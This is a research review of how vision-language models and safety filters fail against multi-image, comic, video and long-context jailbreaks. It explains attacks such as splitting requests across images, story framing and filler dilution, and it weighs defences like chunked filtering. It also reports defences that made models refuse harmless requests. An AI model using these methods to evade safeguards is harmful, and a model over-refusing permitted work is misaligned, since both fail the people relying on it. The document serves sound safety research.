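The refusals in the table include short ones that give no reason, which the researchers consider inferior. These made up 63 percent of GPT-4o mini's safe answers. Without an explanation, a user may not learn what is dangerous about a request, but the refusal still withholds the harmful information. It therefore makes sense to count both kinds when measuring whether refusal carries over.

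### Ability and risk

The paper's title refers to its main hypothesis, that a model becomes more dangerous as it gets better at reasoning across images. A weak model can't work out what the pictures have in common, so it gives an irrelevant reply, while a stronger model finds the connection and answers the harmful request.

Some comparisons support this. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, gave harmful answers in 78.2 percent of cases, compared with 74.7 percent for the ordinary version. Skywork-R1V3 38B, also a reasoning model, gave them in 85.3 percent of cases, compared with 81.4 percent for InternVL3 38B. In both pairs, the reasoning model also misunderstood a smaller share of the cases it answered safely. Qwen2.5-VL's rate of harmful answers rose from 74.2 percent with 3 billion parameters to 85.6 percent with 32 billion.

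Other comparisons point the opposite way. InternVL3's rate rose from 77.8 percent with 8 billion parameters to 81.4 with 38 billion, then fell to 74.3 with 78 billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro was safer than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was safer than both, and GPT-5.1 was the safest. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that the danger is greatest for models near the limit of their ability, and that the leading models solve the puzzles easily enough to still take safety into account.

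The figures fit a simpler explanation equally well, in which ability raises the risk and better safety training lowers it. The leading companies may have done more of that training, perhaps including examples with several images. Researchers could test the two explanations by varying the difficulty of the puzzle for one model while keeping the hidden request the same. If the leading models are safe because the puzzles are easy for them, harder puzzles should make them less safe. The evidence on divided text gives this prediction some support, since GPT-oss-120b was least safe when it had little room to reason and the fragments were hard to combine.

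### Attention during harmful answers

Chen, Lu and colleagues also looked for signs of overload inside four open models. As a model writes each token of its answer, it draws on the earlier tokens to different degrees. These degrees, called attention weights, add up to 1. Their entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

where p₁ is the weight on the first token, p₂ the weight on the second, and so on. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, H is about 6.9. Over ten tokens it is about 2.3, and if all the attention goes to one token it is zero.

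With several images, harmful answers had lower entropy on average than safe ones, meaning the models focused more narrowly when writing harmful answers. In the two ordinary chat models, this difference appeared across many layers, the successive stages of computation. In the two reasoning models, it appeared mainly in the early part of the output, roughly where the model reasons before answering. The researchers found no clear pattern with one image. They suggest that models may focus on solving the puzzle and have too little capacity left for safety.

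This correlation has several other possible explanations. The harmful and safe answers came from different cases. If some relations both require narrow attention and make harmful answers more likely, entropy would differ even if attention had no effect on safety. The analysis also excluded answers shorter than 1,000 characters, which removes most refusals, so it mainly compares long harmful answers with long evasions. Detailed instructions may require closer attention to particular words and objects than a general essay does.

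Answer length is a less likely explanation, because GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's harmful and safe answers to cases with several images averaged almost the same length, about 2,480 tokens, but still differed in entropy. A stronger test would change a model's attention directly, for example by forcing it to spread more widely, and measure whether refusals became more common.

### More images or divided content

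*DMN* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates the number of images from their content. The researchers built an attack that spreads the words of a request over several images, adds related pictures and written descriptions, and gives the model an unrelated puzzle to solve at the same time. They tested it on ten models with 500 requests from the existing SafeBench collection. The attack succeeded 89.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 7.3 percent for the same requests as plain text.

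Blank images barely affected the attacks' success rate. When Xu and colleagues added about 19 of them to each plain-text request, the rate rose from 7.3 to 7.7 percent, or about 18 more harmful answers out of 5,000. Blank images also made little difference when the request was already divided, with or without related material. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues took two older single-image attacks and repeated the image 10 or 20 times. One attack's success rate stayed at about 20 percent, and the other's rose from 30.2 to 31.6 percent.

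The number of images alone therefore seems unimportant, at least up to about 20. But some models accept hundreds, and blank pictures are easy to ignore. A more realistic test would use many more filler images, such as ordinary holiday photos or scanned pages. Even at Gemini's rate of 258 tokens for a small picture, 19 images add only about 5,000 tokens, less than the average text in *LongSafety*.

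To measure the effect of division, Xu and colleagues compared a request spread over several images with the same request written in one.

| Content of the input | Request in one image (% harmful) | Request divided among images (% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 34.6 | 48.4 |
| Request and related material | 74.8 | 79.4 |
| Request, related material and puzzle | 81.5 | 89.3 |

Dividing the request raised the success rate by 14 points when nothing was added, by 5 points with related material, and by 8 points in the full attack. (Elsewhere the paper gives 51.6 percent for the divided request alone, which would make the first effect 17 points. It doesn't explain the difference.) But even without division, the full attack succeeded 81.5 percent of the time, 74 points more than the plain text, compared with 82 points more for the complete method. Related material had a much larger effect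 than division, adding 31 points to the divided request and 40 to the undivided one.

The attack by Xu and colleagues also divides the request differently from the text tests by Fu and colleagues. The model only has to read the words to recover an explicit request, whereas in the text tests it had to infer the aim. This may be why division reduced safety by less than the 44 points that Fu and colleagues measured. How the request was cut up made little difference. When Xu and colleagues used an existing method that splits one picture of the text into four quarters, the success rate was 46.7 percent, close to the 48.4 percent for separate words.

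The puzzle itself adds a small effect. With five blank images that the model could ignore, the success rate stayed at 80 percent. It rose to 83.2 percent when the model had to report where the blank images were in the sequence, to 86.9 percent when it had to sort pictures of cats and dogs, and to 89.3 percent with the puzzle used in the full attack. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL 7B devoted a larger share of its attention to the extra images when the task was harder. They take this as evidence of distraction, which is similar to Chen, Lu and colleagues' suggestion that solving puzzles takes capacity away from safety. However, the attention finding is only a correlation, measured in one small model.

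The high success rates don't depend on a single judge. GPT-4 judged the main results. A stricter method that counts only the worst score on a five-point scale gave 83.8 percent, and Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, gave 87.9 percent. SafeBench includes questions about law, money and health, whose answers are often fairly harmless. The success rate was 73 to 85 percent for those questions and above 94 percent for categories such as fraud and malware.

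### What the images show

A single picture can weaken refusal by what it depicts. In *MMJailBench*, Wang and colleagues paired the same harmful requests with different images. Without an image, 34.8 percent of the requests drew harmful answers. The rate was 35.5 percent with a nature photograph and 37 percent with a blank image, but 47.7 percent with a document that appeared to authorise the request and 45.2 percent with an identity card. The document and the identity card make the request look legitimate, as a page of chemistry text does for a question about chemicals.

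The related material in the attack by Xu and colleagues may work partly this way. It also supplies details that the model can use in its answer, and the answers became longer as the researchers added more. Some of the material was text, so its effect doesn't come from the images alone.

Moving a request from text into an image doesn't generally make it more dangerous. Wang and colleagues found that models gave harmful answers to 50.7 percent of requests in plain text and 40.6 percent of the same requests written in an image. The difference remained when they excluded the requests that the models had misread. Xu and colleagues report an increase from 7.3 percent for plain text to 34.6 percent for one image, but their image also contained an empty numbered list for the model to fill in, while their plain text contained only the request. The list is a more likely cause of the increase than the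 image.

The models that did best with one image were not safe against the combined attack. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to only 2.2 percent of the *MMJailBench* cases, the lowest rate of 16 models, but to 83.2 percent of the SafeBench requests in the full attack. The two tests used different requests and judges, and the second used a method designed to succeed. Even so, a developer who saw only the first result would have had no reason to expect the second.

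### Comic strips

One image can also contain several pictures. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) placed 200 harmful requests in three-panel comic strips. The first two panels set a scene, and the third contains a short version of the request. The accompanying text is an instruction to complete the story.

The researchers compared how 20 models responded to the comics and to the same requests in plain text. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 14.5 percent of the requests in plain text and 90 percent in comics. For GPT-5.1, the rates were 6.5 and 39 percent. But each request appeared in up to five different comics and counted as answered if any of them drew a harmful answer, which exaggerates the effect. Every request had a comic about a character writing an article, so this type allows a comparison of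 single tries. With it, the rates were 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15 percent for GPT-5.1. GPT-5 mini's rate fell from 8.5 percent in plain text to 1.5 percent in comics.

The number of panels made little difference. When Tan and colleagues removed either the first or the second panel and retested three small open models, success rates across all the comics changed by no more than six points, and rose more often than they fell. They also tested the same models with the story as text only, or with the short version of the request and no story.

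| Model | No story (% harmful) | Story as text (% harmful) | Story as comic (% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 39.0 | 65.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 |

For Gemma and Qwen, telling the story in words weakened refusal about as much as the comic did, or more. Only Llama was clearly less safe with the comic. So most of the danger seems to come from the story and the request to continue it. When Tan and colleagues wrote the requests on unrelated pictures, without a story, the models were safer than with plain text. Averaged over all 20 models, about 11 percent of the plain-text requests got harmful answers, compared with 5 to 6 percent of those on pictures.

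People also checked 2,869 of the answers. For harmful requests, the majority vote of the three automatic judges flagged 10 percent of the harmless answers as harmful and missed 18 percent of the harmful ones. Errors this large can't explain a rise from 14.5 to 64 percent, but they make small differences between the safest models hard to interpret.

### Warnings and filters

Xu and colleagues tested four existing defences against their attack. Two that add safety instructions to the prompt reduced the success rate from 89.3 percent to 72 and 65.2 percent. A third, which turns images into text, reduced it to 66.2 percent, and QwenGuard, a safety filter for images, only to 78.5 percent. Such tools may fall short partly because developers built them for single images. According to *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026), most work on image moderation still covers one image at a time or one image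 with text, and can miss a harmful meaning that arises only from the combination.

The researchers then built their own filter by giving GPT-5 a long instruction to examine all the images and text together and look for harmful content spread among them. The filter cut the attacks' success rate to 28.9 percent, stopping about two thirds of those that would otherwise have worked. GPT-5 had answered 83.2 percent of the requests harmfully when it was the target, but it can evidently recognise much of the harm when told to look for it. GPT-oss-20b and GPT-5.2 did the same with divided text when Fu and colleagues added a reminder.

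This comparison changed both the model and the instruction, and GPT-5 is far more capable than QwenGuard, which has 7 billion parameters. Running GPT-5 with QwenGuard's usual instruction would show how much the special instruction contributes. The people who designed the attack also wrote the special instruction, an advantage that a company may lack.

The filter blocked five of 200 ordinary tasks with several images (2.5 percent), some of which contained slightly harmful material. This is encouraging, but the tasks test general reasoning and rarely touch on sensitive subjects. The filter is instructed to treat borderline inputs as dangerous, so it might block a much larger share of the photos that a doctor, a journalist or a police officer would upload.

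Tan and colleagues also made harmless comic strips on the same sensitive subjects and tested two defences that add safety instructions, one of which also alters the image. Both defences made most models safer on the harmful comics, although the Gemini models remained vulnerable. But on the harmless comics, the refusal rate rose by more than 80 percentage points for several models, and some small models refused to explain how to introduce yourself. These figures are inflated because a request counts as refused if the model refuses any of its comics. Even so, a rise of that size would make the models useless for such material. Asking a model to review and rewrite its own answer caused few extra refusals but prevented less harm.

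Broomfield, Ingebretsen and colleagues had already seen the same conflict in 2024. In *Decompose, Recompose, and Conquer*, they tested six leading models of that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with requests split or encoded across several images. Their collection, MultiBench, contains 1,100 prompts. The models that refused the harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones encoded in the same way. They may have learned to react to the unusual form of the input rather than its meaning, which is a poor basis for handling ordinary sets of images.

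### Video frames

Most vision-language models process a video as a series of still frames, so a short clip is a set of images. The available results again suggest that varied content matters more than the number of frames. Xu and colleagues compared attacks using one related picture with attacks using a video on the same subject, whose frames are nearly identical. Across ten models, the average success rate was 4.5 percent for the picture and 8.8 percent for the video, but almost all the increase came from one model, Qwen3-VL-plus. For the other nine, the rates were about 4 and 5 percent.

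Videos with more varied content have a larger effect. *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (2026) compares videos made of one to four clips and finds that every model was least safe with four. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, going from one clip to four raised the attack success rate by 18 points when the request was openly harmful and by 11 when it was not. Averaged over the models, the rate for openly harmful requests about illegal activities rose from 43.2 to 63.2 percent. More clips also make the video longer, but the results with nearly identical frames suggest that length alone would not have this effect. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) likewise reports that models are less resistant to attacks designed for video than to single-image attacks converted to video.

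Splitting a request across video frames doesn't always help an attacker. *SceneJail* (2026) describes an attack that places a request in a video scene. On SafeBench, it succeeded 78.9 percent of the time when the request stayed together and 76.6 percent when it was spread over successive frames. The scene may already account for most of the attack's success, as the story does in the comics, and a model that has to collect words from different frames can miss some of them.

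Tests with videos therefore need to check whether the model understood the input, just as tests with text do. *V-DEAL* (2026) counts refusals separately from other harmless answers to requests with videos. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) tests recognition directly, by inserting a violent, criminal or pornographic clip into an ordinary video and asking the model whether the video contains such material. Using both measures on the same videos would show whether a model that gives a harmless answer has noticed the harm.

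## Do separate safety filters still detect harm in long inputs?

Most safety filters cope no better with long inputs than the models they protect, even though they only have to label a request, not answer it. In the most detailed test so far, the share of unsafe inputs that filters caught fell by 50 percentage points on average as inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 words. Checking a text piece by piece recovers much of this loss, but it raises more false alarms and can miss harm that is spread over several pieces.

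### Unsafe recall from 250 to 32,000 words

For *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues took labelled prompts and answers from 17 existing collections and surrounded each one with Wikipedia text. The inputs had eight lengths, from about 250 to 32,000 words, with the labelled passage at the beginning, the end or one of three points in between. Since the filler was harmless, each of the 30,400 inputs kept its passage's label. They tested 13 open filters. Two have a middle label, "controversial", which can count as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose), so there are 15 configurations. The table shows six of them.

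| Filter | Unsafe recall, 250 words (%) | Unsafe recall, 4,000 words (%) | Unsafe recall, 32,000 words (%) | Safe recall, 250 words (%) | Safe recall, 32,000 words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 84 | 81 | 69 | 81 | 80 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92 | 87 | 50 | 67 | 78 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 88 | 80 | 33 | 85 | 95 |
| NemotronGuard V3 8B | 78 | 37 | 17 | 86 | 54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66 | 26 | 15 | 92 | 98 |
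| WildGuard 7B | 86 | 14 | 0.1 | 84 | 57 |

WildGuard did slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard on short texts, but at 32,000 words it caught only two of 2,200 unsafe inputs, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught more than two thirds. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is the largest filter in the test, but size alone doesn't explain its result. The second largest, Llama Guard 4, saw its detection rate fall from 56 to 7 percent as inputs got longer.

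Safe recall, the share of harmless inputs that a filter labels safe, rose by only 1.3 points on average, but individual filters changed much more. Most labelled more inputs safe as the text grew, which raised their safe recall by up to 17 points. WildGuard and NemotronGuard V3 lost 27 and 32 points, largely because they often failed to produce a readable label. At 32,000 words, this happened with 40 percent of WildGuard's inputs, and Chen and colleagues counted every such case as an error. The published figures imply that WildGuard gave no readable label for at least 37 percent of the unsafe inputs, rather than labelling them safe. A company could treat a missing label as a sign of harm, but it would then block many harmless documents too.

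Some filters also received inputs longer than their context windows. ShieldGemma is built on Gemma 2, which has a window of about 8,000 tokens, and it detected no harm in inputs of 16,000 words or more. But its recall had already fallen from 41 to 7 percent at 4,000 words, or about 5,500 tokens, which still fits in the window.

The position of the unsafe prompt mattered more as the text grew. At 250 words, filters caught prompts at either end of the text 7 percentage points more often than prompts in between. At 16,000 words, the difference was 31 points. The kind of filler mattered less. When the researchers replaced the English Wikipedia text with real conversations, computer code or Chinese text, the recall of six filters still fell by 33 to 41 points.

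General-purpose models used as filters have the same weakness. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger found that leading models miss dangerous actions by coding agents more often in longer transcripts, although more reasoning usually helps.

### Dilution and length

Chen and colleagues also filled inputs of each length with copies of one unsafe passage to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. The table shows average unsafe recall for the 13 filters at their stricter settings.

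| Rest of the input | 250 words (%) | 32,000 words (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 76 | 25 | 51 |
| Copies of the unsafe passage | 85 | 68 | 18 |

If the two effects add up, length accounts for about 18 of the 51 points and dilution for the other 33. But an input full of copies gives a filter hundreds of chances to detect the harm, which may hide part of the effect of length. A fairer control would be a long text that is harmful throughout but not repetitive.

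*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested a safety filter on prompts of different lengths. The filter, kNNGuard, compares a model's internal activity for a new prompt with its activity for 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples. Among prompts of up to 256 tokens, it gave a harmful prompt a higher risk score than a harmless one 74% of the time. Among prompts above 1,000 tokens, this fell to 55%, where chance is 50%.

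Dilution can't be the main reason for this drop, because a separate check found the harmful subject about equally well in the first, middle and last parts of the long prompts. But the stored examples were all short, and a model's internal activity changes with length whatever the text is about. Using long examples for long prompts raised the score from 0.55 to 0.72. The audit covers only two small models and prompts of up to about 6,500 tokens, but it suggests that length can hurt detection more than *LongGuard* implies when a filter has only short texts to compare against.

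Adding a few documents can also change a filter's label, even if the input does not become very long. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five retrieved Wikipedia passages. On average, the passages changed the label for 10.9 percent of the questions, and 72 percent of these changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its label for 24 percent of the questions, nearly always to the wrong one. When the filters classified answers instead, adding the passages to the question changed 8.4 percent of the labels.

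The first document caused most of the changed labels, and adding more documents raised the number only slightly for most filters. Dilution alone doesn't easily explain this. If a question has 15 words and each document has about 170, one document cuts the question's share of the input from 100 to 8 percent, and ten documents cut it to below 1 percent. If only that share mattered, the later documents should have caused many more errors.

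She and colleagues suggest that filters associate encyclopedic text with safe content. Their test on 1,569 harmless questions supports this. The documents changed about 14 percent of the labels, and two thirds of those changes corrected labels on questions the filters had wrongly flagged. A general drift towards "safe" would also explain why safe recall rose for most filters in *LongGuard*. Telling the filters to ignore the documents usually reduced the number of changed labels, but for four of the five filters, errors made up a larger share of the remaining label changes on harmful questions.

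The filler's subject affects filters less than it affects models. On-topic filler often makes a model more likely to comply, but it raised the filters' unsafe recall in *LongGuard* by 2 to 4 points. Chen and colleagues think that text on the same subject keeps the filter sensitive to the risk. She and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction for most filters that judged answers, so it remains unclear whether on-topic filler helps filters detect harm.

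### From attention to decision

A filter built on a language model gives its verdict after reading the last token of the input. How much the harmful passage affects the verdict depends partly on the attention weights at that point. The model computes these weights with a function called softmax. Each earlier token i gets a score s, and its weight is

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

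Because attention weights add up to 1, every added token reduces the weight left for the others. Suppose an input contains 100 harmful tokens, each with a score 2 points higher than a filler token's. Each harmful token then gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of a filler token. In an input of 250 tokens, the harmful tokens get 739 / (739 + 150), or 83 percent of the attention. In an input of 32,000 tokens, with the same scores, they get 739 / (739 + 31,900), or 2.3 percent, a share about 37 times smaller.

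*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that every token's attention weight shrinks towards zero as the input grows. If d is the difference between the highest and lowest possible attention scores, no token's weight in an input of n tokens can exceed e^d / n.

The measured decline was much smaller than in the example. Chen and colleagues studied six filters and found that attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 between 250 and 32,000 words. One likely reason is that models compute attention in many separate units, called heads, and some heads separate relevant tokens from the rest far more sharply than others do. Veličković and colleagues measured score differences in Gemma 2B, a small model, on a text of about 4,000 tokens, and found an average of 5.7 across heads and a maximum of 14.8. If the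 100 harmful tokens scored 14.8 points above the filler, they would still hold more than 99.9 percent of the attention in 32,000 tokens. Under the theorem, attention must eventually spread out, but a sharp head may not reach that point within the lengths people use. Some attention also goes to the filter's own instructions, and the filler drew relatively little away from them.

Chen and colleagues subtracted each filter's score for "safe" from its score for "unsafe" to get a margin. A positive margin means the filter labels the input unsafe. When filler made the text longer, the margin shrank in all six filters, and in several it often fell below zero. When copies of the unsafe passage made the text longer, neither the margin nor attention to the harmful text generally declined. A shrinking margin doesn't change the label until it falls below zero, which may be why some filters work well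 for thousands of words and then fail.

Attention, margin and recall also rose and fell together after Chen and colleagues controlled for length. The correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. The data cover 48 combinations of filter and length, but only six filters. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out an unknown factor that affects all three measures.

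Two experiments hid parts of the input from the filters, using texts of 8,000 words or more. Hiding all the filler raised average recall from 47.8 to 70.2 percent. Hiding the unsafe passage instead, and leaving an equal amount of filler visible, lowered recall to 24 percent. The improvement therefore came from keeping the unsafe passage, since shortening the input to filler alone reduced recall. But the filters still labelled about a quarter of the inputs unsafe when the unsafe passage was hidden, so some of the original 47.8 percent may not reflect real detection, although hiding text could also confuse a filter.

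The second experiment tested the role of particular attention heads. Five percent of the heads supplied 28 to 52 percent of the attention to the harmful passage. Chen and colleagues selected the 5 percent that most consistently favoured the passage over the filler and multiplied their attention to it by 2, 4 and 8. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change in randomly chosen heads slightly lowered recall.

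These heads contribute to detection, but boosting them recovered at most 6.4 points, while hiding the filler recovered 22. The experiment changed only what the last token drew from the passage in a few heads. Information about the harm can also reach the verdict through other heads and earlier tokens. Lost attention in these heads is therefore one cause of the failure, but probably not the only one.

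### Checking in chunks

If dilution is the problem, a simple remedy is to cut the text into chunks and check each one separately, because a short harmful passage makes up a much larger share of a chunk than of the whole text. Chen and colleagues first ran the filter on the whole text. If it found nothing, they ran it on chunks of 64 to 512 words and labelled the input unsafe if the filter flagged any chunk. They chose the chunk size in advance for each filter and text length.

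They compared this with a second method, which sharpens attention in the selected heads by enlarging the differences between token scores, so the highest-scoring tokens get more of the weight. Unlike the experiment above, this method doesn't require the location of the harmful passage.

The table gives averages for six filters. The F1 score combines unsafe recall with precision (the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe) and is high only when both are high.

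| Method | F1 score (%) | Harmless inputs flagged (%) | Tokens processed at 32,000 words (multiple of one reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 64.9 | 16.9 | 1.0 |
| Chunks | 82.0 | 29.4 | 2.9 |
| Sharpened attention | 76.4 | 21.9 | 1.8 |

Splitting the input into chunks gave the larger gain and works with any filter, including one available only over the internet. Sharpening requires access to the filter's internal computations, but it takes less computing power and causes fewer false alarms.

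Splitting inputs into chunks also helped against deliberate attacks. Average unsafe recall rose from 74 to 100 percent on many-shot prompts, and from 65 to 81 percent on requests hidden in on-topic filler using the method of Shah and colleagues. Before chunking, one filter, YuFeng-XGuard, caught only 11 percent of the many-shot prompts, mostly because the examples led it to write something other than a label. It caught them all when they were split into short chunks. But these two collections contain only harmful inputs, so a filter that flagged everything would also score 100 percent.

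Splitting long inputs into chunks most helped the filters that were weakest on long inputs. Across five test collections, it raised NemotronGuard V3's average score by 40 points and Qwen3Guard's by 2, but did not raise PolyGuard's.

Document search programs can also miss details in long inputs. Some represent each document by a single list of numbers, which has to summarise everything in it. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) tested how well such a program found a small detail in documents of different lengths. At 4,000 tokens, the program did as well with one list per document as with one list for each chunk of the document. At 32,000 tokens, its success rate fell to 0.08 with one list per document but stayed above 0.64 with one per chunk.

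Another approach is to change softmax itself. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document in very large collections to the spreading of attention. One remedy it studies multiplies all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. In the example of 100 harmful tokens, if the adjustable part of the factor is set to the study's starting value of 0.43, the harmful tokens would receive 96 percent of the attention in a 32,000-token input. This assumes that the harmful tokens already have the highest scores. If the model scores some filler higher, the multiplication makes the error worse.

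### False alarms

Every chunk is another chance to flag a harmless text. If a filter wrongly flags a proportion p of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, then it flags a harmless text of N chunks with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless chunks would flag at least one chunk in 47 percent of harmless documents that are 64 chunks long (1 − 0.99^64). To keep the false-alarm rate for whole documents at 1 percent, it could flag only about one harmless chunk in 6,400.

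With 512-word chunks, Chen and colleagues found that the six filters wrongly flagged 14 percent of harmless one-chunk inputs and 35 percent of harmless 64-chunk inputs. If each chunk had independently carried a 14 percent risk of error, the filters would have flagged almost every 64-chunk input. Most errors probably came from the labelled passages, some of which were designed to resemble harmful requests. The researchers had also screened the Wikipedia text they used as filler, so the added chunks were unusually clean. Even so, smaller chunks caused many more errors, and with 64-word chunks the filters wrongly flagged 75 percent of harmless 32,000-word inputs. News archives, medical records and crime novels would probably cause more false alarms than the screened Wikipedia text.

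The F1 score understates how serious this would be in practice, because 58 percent of the test inputs were unsafe. Suppose a company receives 10,000 long documents, ten of them harmful. At the measured rates, checking in chunks would wrongly flag about 2,900 documents and reading each text whole would wrongly flag about 1,700, while either method could catch at most ten harmful ones.

Google DeepMind faced the same trade-off with its filters for requests about cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it processes the input. Probes add little computation because the model produces this activity anyway. A simple probe scores every token and takes the average, so harmless text directly dilutes the score. If 100 harmful tokens score 1 and all others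 score 0, the average is 0.4 in 250 tokens and 0.003 in 32,000.

The researchers trained most of their probes only on shorter inputs and tested them on harmful requests placed among large amounts of code. The table shows how often each probe missed an attack and how often it flagged harmless inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless inputs flagged (%) |
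|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Sum of 20 separate maximums | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |

The long and short attacks used different requests, so the difference between the two columns isn't an exact transfer gap. Even so, the two kinds of average clearly failed on long inputs. The highest window average avoided this failure and added few false alarms. Taking 20 separate maximums caught every long attack but also flagged most harmless inputs. Training the weighted average on long inputs reduced its misses to 1.3 percent, but the training cost 22 times as much.

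A second filter can remove many of the false alarms. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system at Anthropic in which a filter that uses little compute checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate filter. The first filter is allowed to raise many false alarms because its flags don't lead directly to refusals. In one version, it passed on about 10 percent of the traffic. The final system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, a figure that covers inputs of every length.

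The same two-filter arrangement could make filtering in chunks more practical. If the chunk filter flags 47 percent of harmless long documents, and a second filter wrongly confirms 1 percent of those, the company blocks about 0.5 percent of its harmless documents. However, the second filter can't catch harmful documents that the first one missed. It could also miss a harmful passage surrounded by filler in a long document, so it would help to mark which chunk was flagged.

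### Harm that no single chunk shows

Checking in chunks works only if at least one chunk looks harmful by itself, which may not be true of divided requests. If the three emails about Ana's party fell into three chunks, a filter for surprise parties would check the free evening, the cake and the request to keep quiet separately. Longer or overlapping chunks help only if the fragments are close together.

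*ChunkRank* (2026) gives an idea of how much is lost by reading a document in chunks, using harmless questions. It compares a model that answers from separate chunks with Claude Haiku 4.5 reading the whole document. On two collections of questions, the results were close, with 36 for chunks and 35 for the whole document on one, and 59 for chunks and 57 for the whole document on the other. On a third, where the answer depends on facts from several passages, the scores were 34.6 for chunks and 55.1 for the whole document.

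Ronchetti found the same limit within a single filter. Scoring a long prompt every 256 tokens improved the detection of harmful subjects from 0.72 to 0.83. But it lowered the filter's performance from 0.61 to 0.56 at checking whether an answer agreed with the document before it. The answer came at the end, so most of the scores covered parts of the document without the answer.

People can also exploit the assumption. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Overflow* that a filter that checks a long input in chunks can miss harmful content spread thinly across it, even though the model behind the filter can still use that content. Filters that check one image at a time can also miss harm spread across several images.

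Judging the answer along with the input avoids part of this problem, because a model that complies with a divided request brings the fragments together in its answer. Anthropic's earlier system had one filter for the input and another for the answer alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a filter that reads the answer in the context of the whole conversation. Testers who tried to get past the new filter found 0.009 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the earlier system. The new filter used about 50 percent more computation before the researchers added the lightweight first stage.

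A filter that reads the whole conversation can still miss harmful content diluted by a lot of other text. Adding a filter that checks the text in chunks would cover more cases, since it catches a harmful passage in a long text, while the whole-conversation filter can catch fragments scattered through a short one. Fragments scattered through a long text remain the hardest case for both filters. Fu and colleagues' four forms of each request, with and without filler, would be a good test of how often the two filters together miss such fragments.

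## Which explanations fit the failures?

Researchers have proposed at least six explanations, and none fits every failure. Filler and repeated examples seem to weaken an internal signal that refusal depends on. Safety training seems to fail on divided requests mainly because models judge what an input states more reliably than what they infer from it. The stronger evidence comes from experiments that change one thing, such as the training examples or part of a model's internal activity, and check whether refusals change, which can reveal a cause. Other experiments only find that two measurements are correlated.

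### Training on a narrow range of inputs

A model learns language from a huge variety of text, but its safety training uses far fewer and more uniform examples. The model can therefore understand many kinds of input in which it never learned to refuse harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call this mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*.

They tested the idea on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. GPT-4 answered one of the unmodified requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. When the requests and answers were in Base64, a standard code that represents data as letters and digits, GPT-4 answered 11. Another test, closer to added filler, placed the harmful request in a series of unrelated ones. GPT-4 answered 14 of these harmful requests and Claude answered 15.

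Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it on them, and it even refused a harmless request in the same form. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the related prediction that attacks that fail individually can succeed together because the combination is further from the training examples. It reports support for this, but a combination also gives an attack more ways to work, so it could succeed even if being further from the training examples made no difference.

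Wei and colleagues couldn't see the companies' training data, so their evidence about the cause is indirect. Experiments that change the training data are more convincing. Ackerman and Panickssery's model resisted new many-shot attacks only when some of its training attacks had used made-up speaker labels. A Google DeepMind probe that had missed most long attacks caught nearly all of them after training on long inputs.

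This explanation is weak because it can fit almost any result. Whenever a model fails, one can say that the training didn't cover the input, and otherwise that it generalised. A stricter version is that refusal weakens as inputs become less like the training examples, but this is wrong in several cases. Random words and web-page code are surely less like an ordinary chat than a paragraph about the subject of the request, yet the paragraph usually weakens refusal more. Most models also refused plainly stated requests inside 64,000 tokens of an old book, even though such an input looks nothing like a one-line message.

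Wei and colleagues proposed a second mechanism, competing objectives. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an input can bring these aims into conflict. This conflict better explains the effect of relevant text, which makes a question look like ordinary work, but it doesn't explain why the Llama 3.1 models became less safe with random words.

### Safety in the first few words

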